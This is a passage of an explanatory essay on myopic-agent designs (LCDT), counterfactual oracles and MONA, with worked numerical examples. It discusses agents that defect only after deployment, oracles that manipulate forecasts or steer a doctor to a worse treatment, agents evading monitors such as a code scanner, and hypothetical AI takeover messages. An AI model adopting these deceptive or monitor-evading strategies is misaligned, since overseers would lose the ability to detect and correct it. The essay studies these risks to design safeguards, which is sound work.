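The harvest is 20 kg by default. Turning up the heater adds 5 kg, and overtime by the gardener adds 10 kg. The gardener works overtime 10 percent of the time if the agent doesn't ask, 50 percent if it asks honestly, and 90 percent if it falsely says that the owner has ordered overtime. The agent can take only one of four actions: do nothing, turn up the heater, ask honestly, or lie. It initially considers them equally likely, so under LCDT it expects a 40 percent chance of overtime whatever it does.

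| Action | Expected harvest, causal decision theory | Expected harvest, LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 + 1 = 21 | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| Turn up the heater | 25 + 1 = 26 | 25 + 4 = 29 |
| Ask the gardener honestly | 20 + 5 = 25 | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| Lie to the gardener | 20 + 9 = 29 | 20 + 4 = 24 |

The causal reasoner lies, while the LCDT agent turns up the heater because it sees no difference between lying to the gardener and doing nothing. It expects 29 kg and will get 26 on average, but this error doesn't affect its choice. With a different prior, all the figures in the last column would rise or fall together, and the heater would still be ahead by 5.

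The prior can matter when the heater's effect on the harvest depends on what the gardener does. Suppose the extra tomatoes rot unless the gardener stays to pick them, and heating uses energy worth 1.5 kg. With a 40 percent chance of overtime, the heater adds an expected 2 kg, so it is worth 0.5 kg after energy. If the agent had been nearly certain that it would leave the gardener alone, the chance would be close to 10 percent and the heater would be worth about −1 kg. Shimi and Hubinger don't know how an agent should calculate this prior, though the prior doesn't affect the choice in their test problems.

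LCDT resembles Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective, which also removes the credit for changing some part of the world. One reader who had worked on similar designs pointed out that LCDT removes the agent's incentive to control other agents' decisions. Farquhar and colleagues ask designers to list the delicate parts of the world, whereas LCDT protects every decision the agent recognizes as another agent's.

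### Deception in the test problems

In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent has to imitate a human repeatedly. In the last round, the human copies the agent if the agent got every earlier round wrong, and otherwise acts at random. Suppose there are nine earlier rounds worth 1 point each and the last is worth 40. An agent that imitates honestly can expect 9 + 20 = 29 points, while one that deliberately fails the first nine rounds gets 40. Causal and evidential reasoners both fail on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes its earlier answers can't affect the human's last action, so it imitates honestly in every round.

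Another problem models an agent that waits for deployment before defecting. The agent passes through training stages and then deployment stages, but can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, and defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating takes the agent to the next stage, or earns 0 at the last one. With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p has an expected payoff of p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/8. The post gives one third, which is the answer to the standard version of this puzzle with different payoffs. Under either set of payoffs, a far-sighted agent sometimes cooperates in the hope of defecting later.

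An LCDT agent always defects. In training, it thinks its action can't influence the overseer, so it is indifferent, and in deployment it gains by defecting. The designers want this result because an agent with bad incentives then reveals them during training. Hubinger says in the comments that the point of LCDT is to make an agent that is never deceptive, not one that is aligned. If it misbehaves in deployment, it should also have misbehaved in training, where developers can correct it.

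LCDT also gives an agent no reason to rewrite itself, since the agent doesn't believe doing so would change its future decisions. Shimi and Hubinger considered a weaker version that allows influence to pass through one other decision before being cut off. Even that brought back self-modification in most of the test problems, and deception in the imitation problem.

### The cost of ignoring people

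The LCDT agent also sees no benefit in asking the gardener honestly. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that such an agent wouldn't even ask a person to open a door. If a human's approval determines its utility, every action looks equally good to it. The reader who had worked on similar designs thought the agent might do much better with a reward from a sensor, in surroundings where people are only bystanders.

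Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose using LCDT agents mainly to simulate other systems. Their main example is *HCH*, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The agent's utility depends only on how closely its next output matches what HCH would say. It can match HCH well without influencing anyone, and it has no incentive to make HCH easier to predict. It may still give a deceptive answer if the system it simulates would give one.

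Joe Collman, a reader, doubted that the agent could reason sensibly even about simple situations. In his example, the agent considers burning someone's kite. The owner can normally move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. After the kite burns, the owner can only gesture, but the agent has to assume that burning it hasn't changed the owner's choices. The agent could end up 99 percent sure that the kite is gone and 80 percent sure that its owner is still flying it. Almost any action changes what somebody can do later, so Collman thought the agent must either believe that its actions achieve nothing or use a model that contradicts itself.

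Another reader replied that the agent could still calculate a score for burning the kite, but it would predict something odd, such as the owner holding a string attached to nothing and pretending to fly a kite. Hubinger accepted the inconsistency. He said it appears only when the agent chooses an action, so the agent can still learn an accurate model of the world, including how people respond to the agent.

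A distorted model can nevertheless lead to harmful choices. Collman suggested that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would expect its future self to give the same answers regardless. In general, it would accept any amount of damage that occurs through other agents in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that developers would see this in training and correct it, and that an agent imitating HCH wouldn't delete itself because HCH wouldn't. His first point depends on developers finding a version that behaves acceptably in training, which Collman considered difficult for almost any goal other than simulation.

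The agent can also trick people without influencing their decisions. If you are about to press button A, the agent could rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. This changes the result of your choice but not the choice itself. One reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an overseer could catch it. Collman pointed out that it would have no reason to reveal the rewiring either. If developers removed every case they noticed, the others would remain.

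### Planning through machines and future selves

LCDT doesn't limit how far ahead an agent looks. If the greenhouse agent's utility covered the next ten years, it could install an automatic watering system today for the harvest in year ten. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because, based on its prior, it expects that its future self will probably continue the work, even though it doesn't think it is influencing that future self.

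One reader saw a dilemma here. If the agent's prior is that it will do nothing after the present moment, it won't start a long project, but it also won't gather information or think through a problem in several steps. If its prior is that it will keep choosing much as it does now, it can think in steps, but it can also make long-term plans. Shimi and Hubinger replied that the agent can still reason at length when it simulates other systems, though they conceded the difficulty for an agent that solves problems directly.

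Another reader objected to calling this myopia, since the agent plans for future effects on everything except agents. The reader said the suggested alternatives, "selective myopia" and "agent myopia", were better but that "myopia" was still misleading. The criticism seems fair, because every earlier definition in terms of rewards or episodes restricts time in some way and LCDT doesn't. But the researchers wanted myopia because it might prevent deception, and deception requires influencing someone.

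### What counts as an agent

The cuts apply only to decisions that the agent's model tags as made by agents. If the model represents the gardener as nerve cells and muscles, none of which it tags as an agent, the agent can plan which sounds to send to the gardener's ears. Shimi and Hubinger say that LCDT's guarantees then no longer hold. They hope that a large language model would already have a concept of agency from training on text about people, or that it could learn to tag agents as humans do. People often treat things as agents when they aren't, so a model that copied them might tag too many things as agents rather than too few.

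The same problem arises inside the agent's simulations. To reproduce HCH accurately, the agent may need to run something that behaves like a person. If it tags that part of the simulation as an agent, it ignores any effects that pass through that part and can't judge how to improve the simulation. If it doesn't, its rule for recognizing agents has missed something that gives the same output as a person for every input. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. He hoped the agent could simulate people by other means, but admitted that there might be no efficient way to do this.

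Even with these difficulties, LCDT might reduce the problem of specifying myopia to one of specifying agency. That would be progress, because agency is a more familiar idea and seems to be a matter of fact. With a precise test, we might be able to determine whether a thermostat, a dog or a company is an agent without mentioning anyone's interests. But developers would also have to decide whether they get the results they want when a system ignores its influence over everything that passes the test.

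The greenhouse agent has 50 crates of tomatoes to sell in a market. If it sells ten a day, it gets $20 a crate, or $1,000 in all. If it sells them all at once, the price falls to $12 and it gets $600. If it tags the market as an agent and expects a price of $20, both plans appear to earn $1,000. If it tags the market as a machine, it sells slowly, but it can also see that a false rumour of frost would raise the price. Tagging the individual traders instead doesn't help, because the price responds to both real supply and the false rumour through the traders' decisions.

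A similar choice arises over whether to treat a company as an agent or a machine. If the clinic's purchasing agent tags an insulin supplier as an agent, it would see no point in ordering, since it would assume that the order couldn't affect whether the supplier sends insulin. If it treats the supplier as a machine, it can place orders, but it can also invent an emergency to get priority over other clinics.

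Tagging a monitoring program as either a machine or an agent creates a risk. If the AI treats the monitor as a machine, it may look for a way to get bad behaviour past it. If it treats the monitor as another agent, it assumes that the monitor's verdict doesn't depend on the AI's own behaviour, so it won't try to evade the monitor, but the prospect of an alarm won't deter it either. Developers would prefer the agent tag if they rely on the monitor to catch misbehaviour, and the machine tag if they rely on it to discourage misbehaviour.

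LCDT counts the agent's own future decisions as agent decisions, but it doesn't say which systems are future versions of the agent. A retrained model, a copy with different instructions, and the next step in the same chain of reasoning could all qualify. If developers count too few of these, an agent can arrange for a successor to carry out a deception. If they count every step of reasoning, the agent can't plan its own thinking. Their choice depends on how much usefulness they are willing to give up to prevent a particular kind of influence.

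### The decision theories of current language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether language models follow causal or evidential reasoning. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six of the nine always defected when the reported similarity was 0 percent and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

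Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent, then returned to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. The researchers collected ten samples per decision, so small differences between models mean little.

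The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest. They considered their own payoff throughout and rarely argued from the total benefit to both players. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of the samples. This matters for myopia because, if the written reasoning is accurate, many models already combine a narrow goal with the kind of reasoning that a dumb decision theory should exclude. However, they don't apply that reasoning very carefully. Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players.

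More capable models also seem to favour evidential answers more. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation that found this pattern with Claude Opus 4.7. A common test is DTBench, which Epoch AI describes as 407 decision theory questions with correct answers and 130 questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. The attitude score is imprecise because, as Emery Cooper noted, some questions ask whether the model agrees with a particular argument for a theory, which can make the model look less evidential than it is.

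Informal tests give similar results. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) describes a June 2025 test in which every model took one box. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked which decision theory they preferred, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Models may not act on their stated preferences, but these answers give no sign that models become causal reasoners by default as they improve.

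### Whether training could produce the right reasoning

The Kimi experiment, from 2026, tested whether training can change a model's decision theory. Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 responses at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced responses that scored above the group's average.

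If eight responses cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and earns about −0.07 on average. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and earns about 1.07 on average. Training therefore favours defection, even though a group of cooperators would earn 1 each and a group of defectors nothing. Comparing responses within the group removes the benefit of choosing alike, much as the policy gradient update left out yesterday's gift in the daily dilemma.

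Across 1,000 sampled answers, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely after 70 training steps to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal, and two moved the other way. So training on choices also changed the model's views on abstract questions. The researchers caution that developers are unlikely to use such a direct copy of the dilemma, that the pressure may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents, and that other training might easily override it. A reader of the same post thought functional decision theory should also recommend defecting in this set-up. If so, the defections alone wouldn't show which theory the model was using.

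Training of this kind might help with the requirement to defect against copies. It wouldn't produce LCDT, which differs from causal decision theory when an agent can gain by influencing someone. In the greenhouse, lying yields 29 kg on average and turning up the heater yields 26. Training that rewards the actual harvest therefore favours lying and works against an agent that ignores its influence on the gardener.

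Shimi and Hubinger suggest that developers might instead build LCDT on top of a learned model of the world, or inspect a trained model to check whether it reasons this way. Developers could also change the reward to credit the agent with the harvest it would have had if the gardener had behaved as expected. They would then have to estimate that harvest and decide for themselves that the agent shouldn't get credit for changing the gardener's choice.

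## Counterfactual oracles and erasure events

LCDT is meant to make an agent ignore its influence on people by changing how it reasons. Developers could instead leave the reasoning alone and score the agent only on occasions when it had no influence. This second approach suits an *oracle*, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. An oracle can still change the world it describes, because people read its answers and act on them.

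### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an oracle forecasts next month's price of a commodity. If nobody reads a forecast, the price will be 100. If traders read a forecast of x, they change how much they buy, and the price will be 50 + 0.6x. A forecast of 100 leads to a price of 110, and a forecast of 150 leads to 140. The only forecast that comes true after traders read it is 125, the solution to x = 50 + 0.6x. Such a forecast is called *self-fulfilling*, or a *fixed point*.

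If developers score the oracle by its squared error on forecasts that traders have read, its best answer is 125. The oracle is then perfectly accurate, and the commodity costs a quarter more than it would have without the oracle. As Demski observed, even absolute myopia doesn't remove this incentive.

The choice of scoring rule can make the problem worse. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster does best by reporting what it expects. For a price F and a forecast x, one such rule is −(F − x)² and another is 2Fx − x². They differ only by F², which doesn't matter if the forecaster can't affect the price. Here it can, and the second rule gives a score of 100x + 0.2x². A forecast of 125 scores 15,625, while a forecast of 200 scores 28,000, even though the price turns out to be only 170. The oracle therefore maximizes its score by forecasting the highest number it can.

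Some situations have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the reported probability of a run, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

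If the oracle forecasts a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run, the true probability matches the forecast. Under the paper's quadratic scoring rule, forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both score an expected 0.82, and 60 percent scores 0.52. The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which scores an expected 0.892 and raises the true probability to about 95 percent. Because the rule rewards confidence, an oracle that can influence the outcome can raise its score by making the outcome more predictable. Depositors would have preferred the forecast of 10 percent, but the score does not depend on their preferences.

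Forecasts can also defeat themselves. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers this possibility for a recognized forecaster with enough influence to move the market. Suppose a company raises wages if an oracle predicts a strike, averting the strike, and refuses to if the oracle predicts none, causing one. Neither "yes" nor "no" can then be right. A reported probability can still be right if the true probability changes continuously with it, because a fixed point then always exists, as Oesterheld and colleagues note.

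### How erasure removes the incentive

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assume the worst about an oracle. They suppose that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, and that release would bring it the maximum reward. An oracle that people switch off before reading its answer would have no reason to give that answer, but it would have no reason to give a useful one either. Their *counterfactual oracle* is meant to solve both problems:

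1. People ask about some quantity F, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, a random *erasure event* E then occurs.
3. If E doesn't occur, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only afterwards do people read the answer.
4. If E occurs, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward. The episode then ends.

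The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule and I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure. The oracle's answer can't change the first of these. Nor can it change F in the second, because nobody reads the answer.

The oracle does best by reporting m, the expected value of F given erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke use scoring rules of the form g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where o is the oracle's answer and the curve g bends upward everywhere. Given erasure, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the curve at o. Each tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

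In the price example, the counterfactual oracle answers 100. Both scoring rules now agree, because the price in the scored cases is 100 whatever the oracle forecasts. The oracle also no longer gains from an answer that would persuade people to release it, because the answer can persuade them only if they read it, and in that case the oracle has already received a score of 0.

This safety makes the forecast less accurate about the actual world. Traders who read the forecast of 100 push the price to 110. If they know the formula, they can work out 110 themselves, but publishing that correction moves the price to 116. Publishing 116 then moves it to 119.6, and further corrections approach 125, the forecast the design was supposed to avoid.

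Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When it was public, a company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

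Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests asking an oracle for its prediction both with and without the assumption of erasure, and using the difference to estimate how far the prediction could manipulate people. Here the difference is 25. The prediction made without assuming erasure would need careful handling because it is self-fulfilling.

In machine learning terms, an erasure event selects an ordinary case for training. Wei Dai explains this in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, and Paul Christiano described the same idea as "counterfactual oversight" in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The selection happens after the system has answered, so if the system can't predict which cases will be selected, it can't behave well only on those. Training continues while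 the oracle is in use, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes, although it may perform badly while adapting.

The design is also unusual in that the length of an episode depends on whether people read the oracle's answer. The episode lasts a few moments if they do, but a year if the answer is hidden and is about next year's price. The developers can also only ask questions whose answers they will be able to find out without the oracle's help. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's answer.

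### Limiting the oracle to a few safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers they believe are safe. For example, it might predict which company on a list will have the best-performing shares next week. At the end of that week, it gets a reward of 1 if its choice came first, 0 if it came last, and a value in between otherwise.

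This design depends heavily on a bounded episode. If the oracle optimizes its reward over many questions, it can give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Two oracles can do the same. Suppose the developers think any five-bit message is safe and want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But if they can't score the first half until they have read both, the oracles can jointly deliver a ten-bit message that nobody had judged safe.

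The short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers either. Suppose the price oracle may say only 100, 120 or 140, and these answers lead to prices of 110, 122 and 134. Then 120 has the smallest error, even though the price would have been 100 if nobody had read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. They also show that people can use the design for questions with no objective answer. If the oracle recommends a research project, funders can support that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice did. People have to use judgment both to set the length of the list, which is mainly a safety decision, and to assess the projects, which depends on what they value.

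### Asking again, and asking someone else

The proof for the counterfactual oracle assumes that a hidden answer has no influence. This assumption can fail even if nobody sees that answer, because people who ask an important question and get nothing back will probably ask it again.

Suppose they put the question to a second oracle, which answers 100 on the assumption that both answers stay hidden. People read the 100, and the price becomes 110. The first oracle, scored on that price, should therefore answer 110. If people instead repeat the question to the same oracle, and it can't distinguish the repeat from the original, the answers rise further. With one answer in 100 hidden, an oracle that answers x will usually face a price of 50 + 0.6x even in its training cases. Its best forecast satisfies

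x = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (50 + 0.6x)

This gives about 124.4, so almost all the effect of erasure has disappeared. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking the question again after an erasure.

Following that rule doesn't help a developer if a competitor is asking the same question. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each consult a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer will stay hidden, but takes into account that people will see the other's.

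Suppose traders in the price example act on the average of the forecasts they read. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the price depends on the second's, and vice versa. If both forecasts start at 100, each should move to 110 in response to the other, then to 116, and so on. They settle at 125, or at about 124.4 if each company independently hides one answer in 100. This happens without either oracle trying to influence anything, because each correctly predicts a price that depends on the other's forecast.

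A shared erasure event solves this. If a single random draw hides both answers, the price in every scored case is 100, and both oracles say 100. But the companies have to use the same draw and include every other forecaster with a comparable influence. Rubi and Johannes observe that many systems already make predictions, and that people can produce self-fulfilling ones without any machine, as in an asset bubble. Nobody can erase all of these predictions, so the developers have to decide which forecasters' influence to exclude and which to treat as part of the ordinary world.

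### Messages from a world where the answer was hidden

A stranger kind of leak can happen with only one oracle. Suppose people ask it in January to write out the most influential scientific paper of the coming year. If the answer is hidden, history continues as usual, and a hostile AI might take over in the autumn. That AI could publish any paper, including one with instructions that would lead readers to build the same AI. An oracle that accurately predicts the paper writes it out. In the far more likely case that the oracle's answer isn't hidden, people read the instructions in January.

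This can happen without any bad intentions on the oracle's part, but it requires the hostile AI to go to some trouble for the sake of a world other than its own. That is an unusual motive, and the AI would have it only if it accepts something like the counterfactual mugging. After taking over, the AI might also search for the oracle's hidden answer and give the oracle the maximum score if that answer would have helped the AI. The answer would then affect its own score despite the erasure, which violates the central assumption of the proof. Wei Dai lists this kind of takeover among several problems that the design leaves unsolved, and objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of the design as "both safe and useful".

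The damage such a message does depends on the form of the question. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a hostile AI will control next month's price. The AI would have to set a price of 2,600 to raise the expected price from 100 to 125, and a single number can't carry much information anyway. But if the oracle writes out one paper drawn at random from those it thinks possible, there is a 1 percent chance that the hostile AI wrote it.

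With several oracles, the message could travel further back. If an AI takes over in 2040 and each oracle looks ten years ahead, a message might reach an oracle in 2032 and cause its readers to build the AI then. An oracle consulted in 2025 has 2032 within its range, so the new AI can send a message to 2025. This simple chain can only hasten an AI that would have arisen eventually. If two oracles have separate erasure events, however, people read each one's answer in the world where the other's is hidden. Oracles that reason acausally might then cooperate to create an AI that rewards them both.

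All of this is speculative, since it requires an oracle that can foresee a takeover in detail and an AI with a particular decision theory. Still, it shows that "the world where nobody read the answer" isn't a neutral reference point, because other things can still go wrong in that world.

### How long to stay silent

One proposed repair is for everyone to stop using oracles after an erasure until the period covered by the hidden forecast ends. If the forecast was about the next 30 days, nobody consults any oracle for 30 days. This stops people from asking again and keeps other oracles' answers out of the scored cases. It also breaks the chain of messages, because when an answer is hidden, there is no later oracle to pass a message on. A hostile AI that arises during the 30 days without any oracle's help could still send a message.

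How often the oracle is out of service depends on how far ahead people want to look. Suppose they ask one question a day and hide one answer in 100, so they can use the oracle for 100 days on average before an erasure. With 30-day forecasts, they then wait 30 days, so the oracle is out of service 23 percent of the time. With one-year forecasts, it is out of service 78 percent of the time. Hiding only one answer in 1,000 reduces this to 27 percent, but the oracle then gets a scored example about once every 3.7 years.

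Developers could also limit the oracle in other ways. They could allow only forecasts a few minutes ahead, so that a hostile AI would have to arise and take control within minutes, but this rules out most of the questions people want to ask. They could set a date that no forecast may cover, which would protect all the oracles consulted before it, but every developer in the world would have to agree to it. They could also guard the oracle and shut it down without reward if a takeover seemed imminent.

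Erasure can also do more ordinary harm. Suppose the oracle forecasts floods, and an erasure event hides its warning that a town will flood by the weekend. If the automated system alerts anyone, it spoils the training case. If it doesn't, people who would have left may drown. Developers could exempt floods from erasure, but then the oracle would learn nothing about floods. They could also hide fewer warnings and accept slower learning. The mathematics of the reward works for any probability of erasure above zero, so it doesn't determine how many warnings they should be willing to hide.

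### Consequence-blindness

Erasure is a way of training an oracle to ignore its own influence. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every effect of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They say this is equivalent to following LCDT, and that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

An oracle can have one of the two properties without the other. Someone asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight is describing a fictional world, but may choose the answer that most impresses their friends. An oracle could likewise answer a hypothetical question while aware that real people will read the answer. If its goal is to be accurate over all the questions it will ever receive, it might distort its present answer so that people ask it many easy questions later. If its goal is to minimize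 its total error, it might discourage them from asking any more. Erasure doesn't rule this out, since myopic training can still produce a model with longer-term goals. Rubi and Johannes think that myopia may well arise by default, but say that nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it.

In the comments on Wei Dai's post, TurnTrout also questioned whether the scoring could be independent of the oracle. A physical machine computes the score, and a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Wei Dai first replied that a simple comparison in a secure system seemed much less risky than the alternatives. He later concluded that the training would have to produce a model that minimizes its real error "while pretending that it has no causal influence" on the outcome. He thought this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and found the problem harder than he had expected.

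Even a consequence-blind oracle can reach a fixed point. It may know of a machine that publishes price forecasts without recognizing that it is that machine. It would then predict the machine's forecast and the traders' response to it. If it models both accurately, it answers 125. Rubi and Johannes think this might be less dangerous than a deliberate choice, because the oracle isn't selecting among fixed points to achieve anything. But nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would find.

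They therefore compare several hypothetical worlds that an oracle could describe. In the simplest, this oracle doesn't exist. People there would still want an answer, so they would probably build another oracle, which would face the same question. The predictions pass down this chain of imagined replacements until they reach a fixed point. Supposing that no oracle *can* exist avoids the problem, but such a world may be very different from ours. Rubi and Johannes suggest that it could still produce useful research on AI safety but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Developers also can't train an oracle to predict this world, because they can't randomly resolve some of their questions in a world where oracles are impossible.

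A reader suggested a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, as if by a law of nature. People there would have no reason to build a second oracle, and the world would otherwise resemble ours more closely. Training for this world seems just as hard.

The last option replaces the oracle with a simpler one that gives a fixed answer. If the replacement always forecasts 120, the price in the hypothetical world is 122, so the real oracle answers 122. When traders read this forecast, the price becomes 123.2, so the error is only 1.2.

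| Hypothetical world | Forecast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| This answer stays hidden | 100 | People may ask again or consult another oracle |
| This oracle doesn't exist | 125, if people build an equivalent | Returns to a fixed point |
| No oracle can exist | The price in a world that may differ greatly from ours | Less useful, with no known way to train it |
| A simple forecaster always says 120 | 122 | Someone has to choose the 120 |

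Of the options that avoid a search for fixed points, the simple forecaster gives the most accurate result, but only because its forecast of 120 was already close to the fixed point of 125. If the replacement forecast were always 50, the oracle would answer 80 and the price would be 98. Whoever chooses the replacement therefore influences the real price. Developers could train this version by publishing the simple forecast whenever they hide the real one, provided that traders can't tell the difference. On those days, they would knowingly give traders a worse forecast.

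Which world an oracle should predict depends on why people are asking. A health ministry that wants to know how many people an epidemic would kill without a warning should ask what happens if nobody reads the answer. A hospital ordering beds needs to know how many patients will arrive after the warning, which the safer, counterfactual oracle doesn't predict.

### Scoring rules that try to remove the incentive

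Later work has looked for scoring rules that reward honest forecasts even when people read them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules generally don't. For any strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast matches the probability it brings about, but a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it brings about, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

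They also measured the errors in randomly generated examples, each with five possible outcomes whose probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. Over 948 runs, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of the runs it was above 0.138. These are toy models, but they suggest that the errors needn't be small.

For questions with two possible outcomes, the paper finds that developers can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, if they know a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome. The rule has to penalize mistakes exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might forecast well near two thirds and poorly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

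Accuracy would not determine which fixed point the oracle chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that hold the outcome fixed while improving the forecast, then observe the new outcome and repeat. These methods lead to honest forecasts without rewarding the oracle for preferring one fixed point to another. In the bank example, a process that starts from a forecast of 50 percent moves down to 10 percent, while one that starts from 70 percent moves up to 90 percent. A developer who knows this and picks the starting forecast is choosing whether the bank will probably survive, which matters to the depositors even though the oracle has no preference.

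Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, instead has people ask the forecaster what would happen under each action they might take. If a forecast affects the outcome only through their choice of action, it can't affect the outcome of any particular action. The forecaster can still influence which action they choose.

Suppose a doctor will give a patient whichever treatment an oracle says is more likely to work. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports honestly, the doctor chooses A and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely says that A works only 20 percent of the time but forecasts B honestly, the doctor chooses B and the expected score is −0.56. The oracle gains by steering the doctor to the worse treatment because its result is more predictable.

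Hudson's solution uses two or more oracles and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose the doctor believes the more hopeful forecast for each treatment. If one oracle lies about A while the other is honest, the doctor still chooses A, and the liar ends up 0.22 behind. If both tell the same lie, the doctor chooses B and both get 0, but either could have gained 0.22 by telling the truth. A case that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither oracle gains by bringing it about. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to manipulate the choice, and the training removed manipulation that models had already learned.

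The main proof assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities. The competition could also fail if the oracles are copies that reason about one another. A copy that is certain the other will give the same answer expects a score of 0 whatever it says, so it has no incentive either to lie or to be honest. The method also doesn't fit the price example well, because the forecast affects the price through thousands of traders, and nobody can ask for a separate forecast for each way they might react.

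Where the method applies, the scoring rule doesn't need to contain anyone's values. It rewards only accuracy, whether the treatment cures the patient or fails. The doctor supplies the preference for a cure when choosing the treatment, and has to decide how to weigh it against side effects, cost and anything else the forecasts describe.

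## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval: the method and its experiments

An oracle only has to answer one question at a time, but developers also want agents that carry out long tasks, in which an early step often earns nothing until later steps build on it. A purely myopic agent won't take such steps, just as the can-collecting robot with a discount rate of zero never recharges. If developers reward the final result instead, the agent may learn a series of steps that earns a high score in a way they didn't intend and can't detect.

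Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, is meant to avoid both problems. It rewards each step immediately, but part of the reward is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. Sebastian Farquhar, who had earlier worked on path-specific objectives, led the Google DeepMind team that developed the method and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

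### Hacks that take more than one step

An agent is reward hacking when it gets a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. A single-step hack needs only one action, such as flattering a user who is about to rate the answer. MONA addresses only multi-step hacks, in which an early action leads to a high reward only because of what the agent does later.

Farquhar and colleagues concentrate on multi-step reward hacking because they expect it to be more dangerous and harder to detect than the single-step kind. An agent has more ways to mislead the people evaluating it over many steps than in a single action. It can also reach situations unlike any that people have experienced, which makes its later actions harder to judge.

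If developers add a monitor and train an agent against it, the agent can learn to evade it. In a hypothetical example from the MONA paper, an agent learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send people ransomware. A program that scans outgoing code catches this. If the developers keep rewarding profit and penalize whatever the scanner flags, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

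### Moving foresight into the reward

Let sᵢ be the state of the environment at step i and aᵢ the agent's action. The immediate reward is rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ), and the approval reward rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) states how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. As before, γ is the discount rate. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and the sum runs from the present step to the last one. Each kind of training then pushes the agent to choose the action that maximizes:

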